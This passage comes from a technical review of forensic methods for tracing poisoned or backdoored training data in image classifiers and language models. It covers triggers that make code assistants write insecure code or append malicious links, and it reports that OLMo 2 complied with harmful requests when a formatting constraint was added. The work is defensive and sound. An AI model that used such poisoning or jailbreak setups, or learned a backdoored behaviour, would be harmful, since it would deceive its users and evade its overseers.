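| 1% | 29.2% | 99.4% | 94.9% |
| 3% (the default) | 86.1% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
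| 5% | 93.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 9% | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

Recall was higher for stronger attacks, as expected from the explanation. This helps when repairing a model, because the samples that do most of the damage are the easiest to find, but an accomplice whose samples did not work could go undetected.

### Comparison with adapted defences

Shan and colleagues also tested whether existing defences could do the same job after an attack was discovered. For the backdoors, they used spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from the trained model, and they then flagged the training samples whose activations resembled those of the reconstructed trigger. The table gives precision and then recall, in per cent.

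| Attack and dataset | The loop | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 99.5 / 98.9 | 98.7 / 96.6 | 95.3 / 92.4 |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 99.1 / 99.1 | 91.1 / 97.2 | 96.0 / 93.7 |
| Trojan, VGGFace | 99.8 / 99.9 | 94.8 / 97.4 | 93.1 / 89.8 |
| Eyeglasses, 762 faces | 99.5 / 97.1 | 0 / 0 | 43.2 / 67.4 |
| Malware backdoor, EMBER | 99.2 / 98.2 | 0 / 0 | 2.1 / 15.1 |

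Neural Cleanse performed nearly as well as the loop on images with digital triggers, and its precision on CIFAR-10 was less than one point lower. It found no trigger in the eyeglasses or malware cases, and spectral signatures also did badly on both.

For the triggerless attacks, the comparison used two outlier tests. Deep k-nearest neighbours flags a sample if its label differs from the most common label among the samples closest to it in feature space. The other test flags samples unusually far from the centre of their class. Across Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew on both image datasets, these tests had a precision of 34.5% to 57.9% and a recall of 42.8% to 79.6%.

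Deep k-nearest neighbours reached a precision of 36.1% and a recall of 74.3% for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, which means it found nearly four of the five poison images along with about seven benign ones. Random guessing would have a precision of 0.01%, so Shan and colleagues are wrong to describe these results as similar to random guessing. Someone who could examine a dozen images by hand might be quite happy with the deep k-nearest neighbours result. The loop was still far better, which matters a great deal if the result will be used to accuse someone.

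The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from clustering and how much from using the event. Shan and colleagues' adaptation of spectral signatures doesn't use the event, although an investigator can immediately identify which class to search from the event's wrong label. A fairer comparison would have given that method the same information.

### What the tests leave open

The experimenters planted the poison themselves, which is the only way to measure precision and recall exactly. This also made the problem simpler than a real investigation, because every traced event was a successful attack and every model's training data contained a known set of poison samples with a single purpose. In a separate test, though, the loop correctly classified the evasion attacks and ordinary errors as not caused by poison.

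For a dirty-label attack, the 1,000 events per combination come from only ten versions of one attack, and events from the same version share most of their causes. The very small standard deviations, at most 0.2 points for precision and recall, are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would do on a new dataset. The paper also gives the recall for BadNets on ImageNet as 99.1% in one place and 97.9% in another, apparently for the same setting.

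Shan and colleagues ran the rival defences themselves, and a defence may do worse when tested by people proposing a different one. Their results for spectral signatures also depend on how much of the data was poisoned. In Li and colleagues' tests of Δ-Influence, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned instead of 10%, spectral signatures had a precision of only 3.6% against BadNets.

The models are also smaller than current ones. VGG-16, the network used in the VGGFace test, has roughly 140 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the smallest language model that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

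### What happened when others ran the method

The code for the method is public, but nobody appears to have published a full rerun of the nine combinations. The code's instructions, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, warn that the unlearning step can become unstable on new data and suggest lowering the learning rate if it does.

Jia, Fang and colleagues tested the clustering loop in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. They used 20,431 CIFAR-10 images with very unequal class sizes, planted a trigger in 10% of them, and chose one of the larger classes as the target. The loop found all of the poison but also flagged 18.9% of the benign images. It therefore flagged about 3,500 benign images and about 2,000 poisoned ones, a precision of about 37%. Shan and colleagues had reported 99.5% precision for a backdoor with the same share of poison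 on the full, balanced dataset.

The likely reason is that ordinary images of a large target class also make the unwanted label more probable. Two influence-based methods that start only from the event flagged almost the same share of benign images, 19.1% and 19.4%, which suggests that all three methods had this problem.

Jia and colleagues fixed this by adding a second input, which is an image without the trigger, or even random noise, given the same label as the event. A benign image of the target class supports that label for both inputs, while a poison sample mainly supports it for the event. Clustering the training images by their scores for the two inputs cut the share of benign images flagged to 0.8%, and to 0.2% when the second input was a real image of the class. By the same arithmetic, precision rises to about 93% and 98%.

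Jia and colleagues also adapted the loop to identify malicious participants in federated learning, where participants, called clients, train a model jointly. In each test, a fifth of the clients were malicious. The loop had access to every client's data, and a client was labelled malicious if its share of flagged samples was above average. Over 15 combinations of attack and dataset, the loop missed malicious clients in only two but mislabelled innocent ones in 13. For BadNets-style poison on CIFAR-10, it mislabelled 10 of the 80 innocent clients. Some of these errors may come from the added rule for labelling clients, and the method was not designed for federated learning.

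Jia and colleagues were promoting their own method, so the caution about baselines that researchers build themselves applies to them too. But their result on unbalanced data has a plausible cause, and real datasets are rarely balanced, so the high precision in the original tests may not hold elsewhere. Their result also strengthens the case for replaying control inputs alongside the event.

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) examines a related weakness in Camel, an earlier method for models trained on the private data of several owners. Camel unlearns one owner's data at a time and replays the event. This works when one owner supplied all the poison but does worse when several did, for the same reason that redundant poison can defeat a replay test. *UTrace* shows that in an idealised setting even exact unlearning fails if two owners hold copies of the same poison.

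Rose and colleagues instead score each owner by the cosine similarity between the event's gradient and those of the owner's most suspicious samples. Copies elsewhere in the data don't change this score. The researchers tested the method with ten attacks on image, text and malware classifiers and found it still worked when the attacker spread the poison over several owners. Unlike Camel, Shan and colleagues' loop has some protection against copies, as long as clustering groups them together before the test.

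### Feature clustering without a replay test

The most direct successor, *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026), drops the replay test. It starts from a misclassified image and finds its nearest neighbours, in the network's feature space, among the training images that carry the label it was wrongly given. It then splits these neighbours into two clusters with k-means and treats the cluster whose centre is closer to the misclassified image as the poison. This approach suits Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds its target with poison.

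On CIFAR-10, the method's reported precision is 99% and its recall is 95% with 25 neighbours. With 40 neighbours and a larger permitted change to each image, recall fell to 83%. The results with 25 neighbours look similar to those of Shan and colleagues for the same attack, and this method needs only one pass through the network and one clustering.

The experiment has serious problems, though. In the equation for the decision, the nearer cluster is the poison, but in the pseudocode it is the farther one. The recall is also hard to interpret. The attacker poisoned 10% or 20% of the training data, which on CIFAR-10 is at least 5,000 images, and a search among 25 neighbours can find at most 25 of them. A recall of 95% is therefore possible only if it is calculated over just the poisoned images among those neighbours.

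The attack also seems to differ from the original. Abomakhleb and colleagues' poisoned model classified only 36.7% of ordinary test images correctly, whereas Shan and colleagues' model kept 93.0% accuracy under Bullseye Polytope. A triggerless attack should not affect accuracy on ordinary images, and accuracy this low would alert the model's owner without any forensics. Abomakhleb and colleagues did not run Shan and colleagues' method, so their study neither replicates the earlier results nor shows that the replay test is unnecessary.

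### Newer detectors that need no event

Detection before an attack has improved a great deal since the 2022 comparison, so spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse are no longer the best methods to compare against. *SCR* (2026) compares each training sample with a set of trusted clean ones. Across twelve dirty-label and clean-label backdoors, it found an average of more than 99.5% of the poison on each of three image datasets and flagged an average of less than 2% of the benign samples.

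A low false alarm rate can still mean poor precision when poison is rare. If 1% of CIFAR-10's training images are poisoned, flagging 2% of the benign images would add 990 false alarms to about 500 correctly flagged images, for a precision of about one third.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a few samples that an expert has confirmed as poison and a few confirmed as clean, then flags the training images that resemble the confirmed poison. Against triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10, including Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, it found at least 480 of 500 poison images. It discarded less than 2% of the training data, so its precision was at least about 48%. The loop's recall of 96.8% for Witches' Brew would correspond to 484 of 500 images. A traceback could supply candidates for the expert to confirm, and SAGE could then search for the rest of the poison.

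Newer methods also struggle to separate poison from benign data. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a clean-label attack that defeated PoisonSpot, a 2025 detector that tracks each sample's influence on sensitive parameters, because the scores of poison and benign samples overlapped. None of these studies ran the loop, so its accuracy against 2026 backdoors is unknown.

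## How well it works on language models

In a language model, the event being traced may be a long text, or a behaviour that appears in only a few per cent of answers. The cause can also be accidental, a result of how the developer collected the data. In that case nobody has a list of the samples responsible to calculate precision or recall from. The best available test is to retrain the model without the traced samples and measure how often the behaviour still appears.

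Most studies of language models use only part of the loop. In those closest to Shan and colleagues' experiments, researchers plant a backdoor, so they know which samples a tracing method should find.

### Clustering gradients before training

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, cluster gradients to clean a dataset before anyone fine-tunes a model on it. Their method, GraCeFul, has no event to work from. It has four steps:

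1. Compute each sample's gradient for the output layer, which turns the model's internal features into a score for every token in its vocabulary.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient matrix as a sum of slow and fast waves, and keep only the slowest eighth in each direction.
3. Reduce the result to 32 numbers, using the directions along which the samples vary most.
4. Split the samples into two groups by hierarchical clustering, and discard the smaller group as poison.

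The output layer of Llama-2-7B, the main model tested, has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million. The second step leaves about 2 million numbers per sample.

Wu and colleagues chose the cosine transform because earlier work had found that, at low frequencies, models learn a backdoor faster than their ordinary task. It isn't clear that frequency matters here. The rows of the output layer follow the order of the tokens in the vocabulary, which is largely arbitrary, so low frequency across them has no obvious meaning. The full transform also leaves the distances between gradients unchanged. The benefit may come from reducing the gradients to fewer dimensions, as it would with a random projection.

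The tests used four question-answering datasets with a tenth of the samples poisoned. The trigger was a rare string of letters, a sentence about a 3D film, or a pair of words in different parts of the prompt. Each poisoned sample kept its correct answer but added an invitation to click on a malicious link. Without a defence, the fine-tuned model added the link to 82–99% of its answers to triggered questions. After filtering, the rate fell to zero for all 12 combinations of dataset and trigger.

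Recall was at least 98.4% on three of the datasets and between 87% and 89% on the fourth, WebQA. The reported scores imply a precision of almost 100% throughout. On WebQA with the letter trigger, the filter missed 43 of 340 poison samples, but the model still did not learn the backdoor. This fits the idea that an attack needs a minimum number of poison samples to work, although the missed samples may also have been unusually weak.

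When Wu and colleagues replaced hierarchical clustering with k-means on one dataset, the attacks still failed every time. The choice of layer mattered much more than the clustering method. With gradients from the first attention layer instead of the output layer, the attacks succeeded between 60% and 99% of the time.

Clustering by gradients also worked better than clustering by internal features. CUBE, an earlier filter that clusters the model's last hidden states, caught all the poisoned samples in these tests, but its scores imply a precision of only 14% to 54%. CUBE uses a different clustering method, so the choice of gradients over hidden states may not explain the whole gap.

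### What is lost by trusting cluster size

GraCeFul assumes that the attacker poisoned only a small part of the data, and it always discards one of its two clusters. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GraCeFul on data that violated this assumption. When more than half of the samples were poisoned, GraCeFul's F1 score fell to 50% or less. When no samples were poisoned, it still discarded almost half of WebQA.

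A replay test would avoid the first error. If the smaller cluster is benign, the model still adds the malicious link after unlearning that cluster, so the tracer rules it out and keeps searching in the larger one. The second error would rarely arise, because a tracer starts only after someone has seen the model misbehave. Cluster size also doesn't show which behaviour a cluster teaches, since a few hundred harmless questions in an unusual format could form the smaller cluster as easily as a backdoor.

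GraCeFul also clusters the data only once, so it fails if the most prominent division is between two kinds of benign question. In that case, the loop can discard one kind and split again. But GraCeFul needs no fine-tuned model or unlearning runs, and it took 40 minutes on one dataset of 5,000 samples, while training took about four hours.

Zhao and colleagues took a different route and dropped clustering altogether. Their method, also called GradSentry, gives each sample a score based on how widely its output-layer gradient spreads over different directions. It computes the gradient's $k = 16$ largest singular values $\sigma_j$, which measure the gradient's strength along each of its main directions, and calculates

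$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_k}$$

The score is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The method looks for a gap in the distribution of scores and flags every sample above it. If there is no clear gap, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

The table shows how the two methods performed on the sentence trigger when a tenth of the data was poisoned, and how much data they discarded from clean datasets. Precision is calculated from the reported recall and F1 scores.

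| Dataset | GraCeFul, precision / recall | GradSentry, precision / recall | GraCeFul, clean data discarded | GradSentry, clean data discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% / 89.1% | 58% / 100% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 100% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 100% / 99.8% | 99.4% / 100% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 100% / 99.6% | 95.4% / 100% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

GradSentry caught every poison sample at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. It flagged more benign samples when poison was rare, and its F1 score averaged 82% at rates of up to 5%. Two of the researchers had also worked on GraCeFul, the older method, so there is less reason than usual to suspect that they ran it badly.

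Zhao and colleagues suggest that a poison sample's gradient is spread out because the model has to learn the ordinary task and the backdoor from it together, but a simpler explanation may be that its answer is longer. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term per token. If the loss counts only the answer, an answer of $n$ tokens therefore gives at most $n$ non-zero singular values and a score of at most $\log n / \log 16$, which is 0.5 for four tokens and 0.75 for eight. In one set of tests, the best thresholds were close to 0.75 on three of the four datasets. Ordinary answers in these datasets are often a name or a date, while the poison adds a whole sentence about a link. None of the tests used a poison answer as short as a clean one, so the method may be detecting long answers.

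Both sets of experiments are also easier than a typical investigation because every poison sample teaches the same sentence. An investigator who had seen the malicious link in one of the model's answers could find the poison samples by searching the training data for that link.

### Tracing backdoored code, and a test of the loop

A text search is less useful when the attacker disguises the payload. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied code assistants that suggest unsafe code after a trigger. They fine-tuned Salesforce's open model CodeGen on 80,000 clean Python files and 20 poisoned ones (140 for an attack that needs seven variants of each file). The poisoned files trained the model to write one of three security flaws, such as accepting a web connection without checking the server's certificate. Some attacks hid the unsafe code in comments, and others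 encoded the name of the library it used. Across eight attacks and three flaws, the models produced the unsafe code in 17% to 89% of trials.

Like the method of Shan and colleagues, CodeTracer starts from an event, in this case a prompt and its unsafe completion. It uses GPT-4.1 to describe the unsafe logic in a structured form and extract the relevant lines. A smaller model then finds the 500 training files that contain the most similar functions. Finally, GPT-4.1 judges whether each file contains the same unsafe logic.

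CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poison. Removing the files it flagged cut the attacks' success rate to 3% or less, and a trace took 47 seconds and cost $0.33. The paper's false positive rate of 0.00 is rounded, and it is a share of 80,000 files. In the tests with 20 poison files, CodeTracer flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones, which implies that 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poison. That is accurate enough for repairing a model, but a flag is weak evidence against the person who wrote the file.

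The method also never examines the code assistant's parameters. It finds files that resemble the behaviour, which works here because the model more or less repeats what it learned from the poisoned files. It cannot check whether a similar file had any effect. In one test, the data contained four attacks, only one of which had caused the event. CodeTracer missed at most 2% of that attack's files, but its false positive rate would have rounded to 0.00 even if it had wrongly flagged all 60 files from the other three.

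#### The loop as a baseline

Gao and colleagues also ran Shan and colleagues' method on the same models, and it did badly. This is a rare direct test of the loop on a language model. Each range below covers the eight attacks for one flaw, and each flaw is named after the Python library involved.

| Flaw | Loop, poison missed | Loop, clean files flagged | CodeTracer, poison missed | CodeTracer, clean files flagged |
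|---|---|---|---|---|
| jinja2 | 17–68% | 154–242 | 0–3% | 26–52 |
| requests | 65–86% | 68–197 | 0–2% | 25–72 |
| socket | 68–89% | 237–330 | 0–2% | 28–69 |

In the tests with 20 poison files, these figures imply a precision of about 1% to 9%. After the researchers removed the flagged files, the attacks still succeeded in 7% to 84% of trials. The loop found far more poison than chance would. For one attack, it found 37% of the poison by flagging about 170 files, while 170 randomly chosen files would have contained 0.2%.

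It is hard to know how faithful this version of the loop was, because the paper describes it only briefly and does not explain how signatures were computed for code or what replaced the null label in unlearning. The reported running time is only 85.6 seconds. At the rate of pruning in Shan and colleagues' image tests, isolating 20 files among 80,020 would take 10 to 12 rounds with two unlearning runs in each, which leaves at most about four seconds per run. Fine-tuning a language model on any large part of the 80,000 files would take much longer, so this version probably used a small subset of the data or a much faster substitute for unlearning.

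Gao and colleagues argue that the method failed because backdoored code looks benign and does not form a separate cluster. They do not show the signatures, but the explanation is plausible. K-means is unlikely to give only 20 poison files their own cluster. The unsafe code may also be a few lines in a long file, so the file's gradient would mostly reflect ordinary code. A tracer could compute the gradient for each function separately, much as CodeTracer compares functions instead of whole files.

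The loop computes gradients from the finished model, so their other objection, that gradient methods need gradients saved during training, does not apply.

### An accidental behaviour in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a behaviour that nobody had planted. They worked with OLMo 2, an open language model whose developer publishes the training data and copies of the model from different stages of training. After an earlier round of fine-tuning, the developer trained OLMo 2 on 378,341 preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected response, and the training makes the model favour the accepted response over the rejected one. The developer collected the responses from 20 language models and asked GPT-4o to grade them, then used the highest-graded response as the accepted one and a random other response as the rejected one.

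Instead of gradients, Xiao and Aranguri used differences in activations as signatures. For a pair $d$ with prompt $p$, accepted response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$, the signature is

$$v_d = \bar a(p, r^+) - \bar a(p, r^-)$$

where $\bar a$ is the model's internal activation at a given layer, averaged over the tokens of the response. They computed it with the model from before the preference training. The signature approximates the direction in which training on the pair pushes the model's responses. It doesn't measure a change in the parameters, but it takes no backward pass to compute.

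They described changes in behaviour in the same way. For a test prompt that the model answered differently after preference training, they subtracted the old response's activation from the new one's. A training pair whose signature points in the same direction as this difference is a candidate cause.

#### Finding the behaviour by clustering

To look for unexpected behaviours, Xiao and Aranguri randomly sampled 350 real user prompts and 350 training pairs. They built a matrix of the cosine similarities between each prompt's change and each pair's signature, with prompts as rows and pairs as columns. They then used hierarchical clustering to reorder the rows and columns so that similar ones were together. Like Rosser's Gradient Atoms, this search does not need an event.

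Some of the clusters reflected harmless behaviours. In one, the model had learned to put headings in bold. A separate check found about six bold markers per response after the preference training, compared with one before. In another cluster, the model had learned to give longer replies to greetings.

A third cluster contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the model had refused before the preference training and now answered. The matching training pairs had the wrong preference, since the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. Some of these pairs were quite mild. In one, the user asks for a medieval insult for somebody called Tobi, and the accepted response supplies it while the rejected one declines.

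Further tests showed that OLMo 2 usually refused a harmful request by itself but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 prompts of this kind, with 100 responses to each, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time, but almost never did so before preference training. The 32-billion-parameter version gave harmful responses 25% of the time. Ordinary safety tests would probably miss this because they use harmful requests without formatting instructions.

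The same clusters appeared in further random samples of 500 prompts and 500 pairs. The method also found a new behaviour in the later OLMo 3. Preference training had raised the model's rate of harmful responses to certain role-play prompts from 39% to 70%. A person still has to read the clusters and decide which ones matter.

#### Retraining without the suspects

Xiao and Aranguri found the behaviour by clustering, but used a separate ranking to choose which data to remove. They collected 150 prompts that showed the behaviour, averaged the activation changes into one vector, and ranked all 378,341 preference pairs by their similarity to that vector. They then removed the top pairs and repeated the preference training from the beginning. In other runs, they kept these pairs but swapped the accepted and rejected responses.

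For comparison, they ranked the pairs in two other ways. One used LESS, which compares gradients from a small set of added parameters at several checkpoints. The other asked a language model to score how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful after retraining. The starting point was 7.63%.

| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
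|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activation differences | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity scores | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

With activation differences, removing 30,000 pairs (about 8% of the data) cut the rate by 63%, and switching them cut it by 78%. This is good causal evidence because the researchers retrained the model instead of relying on approximate unlearning. Removing the pairs had no clear effect on mathematics or instruction-following scores. Switching them lowered the mathematics score from 72.5% to about 68%, but so did switching 30,000 random pairs.

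Switching random pairs also reduced the harmful responses, by 35%, so part of the 78% reduction may come from weakening the preference training in general rather than from correcting the pairs that caused the behaviour. Removing random pairs had little effect, so the 63% reduction from removing the identified pairs is better evidence that those pairs caused the behaviour.

The results are much less clear about which signature works better. Gradients did better than activation differences when the researchers removed 3,000 pairs, about as well when they removed 12,000, and much worse when they removed 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores become noisy further down the ranking. But switching the top 30,000 pairs from the gradient ranking worked well, which is odd if many of them were irrelevant. Each result appears to come from a single training run, and the two larger random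 removals differed by 1.5 points, so smaller gaps between methods, such as 2.86% against 3.61%, may be due to chance.

Activation differences cost less. Ranking all the pairs with them took 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor, or about $30. The gradient method took 128 hours and $320, and the toxicity scores cost $500. But the gap depends on which gradient method is used. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy and colleagues computed gradient signatures for 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100s. At that rate, two responses for each OLMo pair would take under seven hours on one processor. However, they used a model with 0.6 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, so there is still no fair cost comparison between activation differences and gradients.

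#### Which models supplied the bad pairs

The responses came from 20 language models, so Xiao and Aranguri also looked for the ones that had contributed most to the behaviour. They counted how many of each model's accepted responses were among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, then removed all pairs involving the four most over-represented models. With the activation ranking, this lowered the harmful rate to 2.33%. When they instead compared each pair with the 150 prompts separately, they got a slightly different set of four models, and removing those models' pairs lowered the rate to 1.17%, a reduction of 85%.

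This would be a poor basis for blaming a data vendor, although it resembles tracing poisoned data to one. The variant's four models wrote the accepted responses in at least 92,622 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset, so removing their data was a much larger intervention than removing 30,000 pairs. The experiment did not test removing four randomly chosen models for comparison. The toxicity ranking picked four models, none of which were on the activation ranking's list, and removing those also cut the rate, to 3.03%. Even the most over-represented model in the activation ranking had fewer than 2% of its accepted responses among the top 3,000 pairs.

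### Harm from data that looks harmless

Insecure code is harder to connect with its effects than the mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2, which looked wrong when read. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make the model give malicious advice or express hostile views on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients reveal the connection.

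The researchers took a Qwen model and a Mistral model that already showed the effect and collected the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They then computed the gradients of these answers and of 12,000 programming examples, half insecure and half secure but otherwise closely matched. They scored each programming example by the average similarity of its gradient to those of the harmful answers.

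A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time on Qwen and 86.5% of the time on Mistral (AUCs of 0.604 and 0.865). If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the higher-scoring half of the examples would be about 57% insecure code on Qwen and 78% on Mistral. The scores do distinguish the two groups on both models, but on Qwen far too weakly to identify individual examples. It is unclear why the models differ.

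#### Filtering a large dataset

Reddy and colleagues then used their simplified version of LoRIF to apply the same idea to Tulu 3, the public dataset of 939,343 examples. Their target was 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset. They clustered these responses but not the training examples. They then ranked every Tulu example by comparing it with the clusters' centres, and removed the top 20% to create SafeTulu.

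They fine-tuned four models on the result and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs. The earlier gradient filter compares each example with both harmful and safe responses.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Language-model judge | Earlier gradient filter | SafeTulu |
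|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is the relative fall from 47.7% to 37.0% on Qwen. SafeTulu had the lowest rate for every model. Its advantage was smaller against ActorBreaker, an attack that builds up to the harmful request over several questions, where success fell by 3 to 7 points. Scores on tests of general ability mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

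The filter used gradients from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it also helped models of other families and sizes. This suggests that a small model could supply at least some of the signatures needed to run the traceback loop on a large one. Transfer is not guaranteed, though, as Reddy and colleagues also found that gradients from one misaligned model did not always match another model's harmful answers.

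The filter removed a lot of data that was probably harmless. It discarded about 40% of two subsets built around harmful prompts, and one of the removed examples is a plain refusal of an illegal request. Refusals should help safety, so the score seems to depend on an example's subject as well as its effect on the model's behaviour. The retraining shows that the removed fifth of the data contained something harmful to safety, but not which part was responsible.

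Reddy and colleagues looked for patterns in what the filter had removed. In one mathematics subset, the filter was 1.7 times as likely to remove an example with a Python error message as the average example. Simple word problems and short programming tasks were over-represented among the removals from other subsets. The researchers treat these patterns as suggestive and propose removing only the examples with error messages, retraining, and repeating the attack. That would test a group of ordinary training samples the way the loop tests a cluster.

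## Checking the traced set before acting on it

The loop finds its responsible set by testing one model on one event, and the result can be badly wrong. In Gao and colleagues' tests on code assistants, most of the files it flagged were benign. Before a company deletes data or confronts a supplier, it should look for evidence that the loop has not already used.

### Whether poison caused the event

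A model may misread a stop sign without any poisoned training data, either because the model is poor or because someone altered the picture at the time of use. Shan and colleagues use the first round of the loop to recognise these cases. If unlearning each of the two clusters on its own weakens the error, the loop can rule out neither cluster, and they conclude that poison was not the cause.

They argue that evasion attacks and ordinary errors depend on the fine detail of the model's loss surface, which changes when the model unlearns any large part of its data. A misclassification caused by poisoning should persist after a clean cluster is removed, because the poison is still in the remaining data.

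They tested the rule on all five datasets with four evasion attacks, two that use the model's parameters and two that use only its outputs. They altered 100 inputs for each attack on each dataset, which made 2,000 evasion events, and added 100 ordinary errors per dataset. The rule classified all 2,500 events correctly, so it produced no false positives. They do not report whether the models in this test were also trained on poisoned data.

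The argument has a gap, because a change in the loss surface could also make the model more confident in its wrong answer. Suppose a model mistakes a truck for a car, and one cluster contains most of the trucks. Retraining without that cluster would probably make "car" more likely. The rule would then treat the cluster as benign, and the loop would keep searching for poison that doesn't exist. This never happened with the 500 ordinary errors, perhaps because functional unlearning pushes much of the data towards equal probabilities and so lowers the model's confidence in most answers. If that is the reason, a more exact unlearning method could make the rule less reliable.

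The rule can also mistake poisoning for an ordinary error, because poison that k-means has divided between the first two clusters can make both look responsible. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave robust recognition of non-poison events to future work. This error couldn't occur in the 2,500 test events, since none of them came from poison. It must have been rare in the main tests, though, because average recall was at least 96.8%, so at most about 3% of the tracebacks can have missed all the poison.

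Retraining on the full dataset with new random seeds helps to distinguish poisoning from evasion. An evasion input tuned to one set of parameters may fail on another, although some still work. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* that a data poisoner doesn't know the seed in advance. The poison therefore has to work in most training runs, so an event that disappears in most of the retrained models is less likely to come from poison.

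Hammoudeh and Lowd also offer a test that doesn't involve clustering. They compute the influence $v_i$ of every training sample on the event and convert it to

$$\sigma_i = \frac{v_i - \text{median}(v)}{Q}$$

where $Q$ measures the spread of the scores in a way that a few extreme values barely affect. An ordinary input has many weak influences and few strong ones, while the target of an attack has an unusual number of very strong ones. They compare inputs by their $\kappa$-th highest $\sigma_i$, preferably among inputs to which the model gives the same label. The test can work even if k-means would split the poison, but an attack with fewer than $\kappa$ samples is much harder to detect.

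### Retraining with a random control

The next check is to retrain from scratch without the responsible set and compare the result with retraining without a random set of the same size. The event's disappearance is not enough evidence by itself. Hammoudeh and Lowd's repair procedure removes samples and retrains until the event is gone, and they note that its success on that event is therefore guaranteed. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) uses the random comparison on image generators to separate the effect of the chosen samples from that of having less data. Xiao and Aranguri removed random samples from OLMo 2's data for the same purpose.

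The random set should also have the same labels as the responsible set. If the responsible set consists of 900 pictures labelled "speed limit", removing any 900 pictures with that label may weaken the class. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses a random baseline that removes samples from the test image's own class. For the Post-it event, the tracer would draw the random set from the other pictures labelled "speed limit", the label the poison carries.

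One training run of each kind is too few. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained models on many random subsets of a dataset, several times on each. On CIFAR-10, the variance in a model's output due to the random seed was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset. On two language tasks, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. Averaging over $R$ runs divides the noise variance by $R$, so seven runs would bring the CIFAR-10 ratio down to about 0.5. A tracer may need fewer runs, because removing the cause of a backdoor should have a much larger effect than swapping one random subset for another.

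Repeating the unlearning on the deployed model doesn't show how much the results depend on the seed used to train that model. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) found that unlearning results can vary more with this seed than with the seed used for unlearning.

Pairing the runs reduces the noise without extra compute. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues gave the full-data model and the reduced models the same starting parameters and the same order of training batches, and deleted each removed sample from its batch without moving the others. They used 50 seeds and 2,550 training runs, which is far too many for a large model, but a tracer can pair five runs in the same way.

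Suppose the event appears in all five models retrained on the full dataset. The tracer then trains five models without the responsible set and five without a matched random set. The table shows how to interpret the four clearest outcomes.

| Event without the responsible set | Event without the random set | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | The event needs something in the responsible set |
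| 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | The set is wrong, or enough poison remains outside it |
| 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Removing this much data with this label ends the event, whichever samples go |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | The random set contains something the event needs |

If the choice of set made no difference, five events among ten runs would produce the first result with a probability of 1 in 252. With three runs of each kind, the probability would be 1 in 20. Even a clear result does not show that every sample in the set contributed, because a set of 100 poison samples and 800 benign ones would produce it too. The last outcome should be rare. If it occurs, the random set may contain poison that the loop missed, or clean data that the poison needs to work, as in *Homeopathic Learning*.

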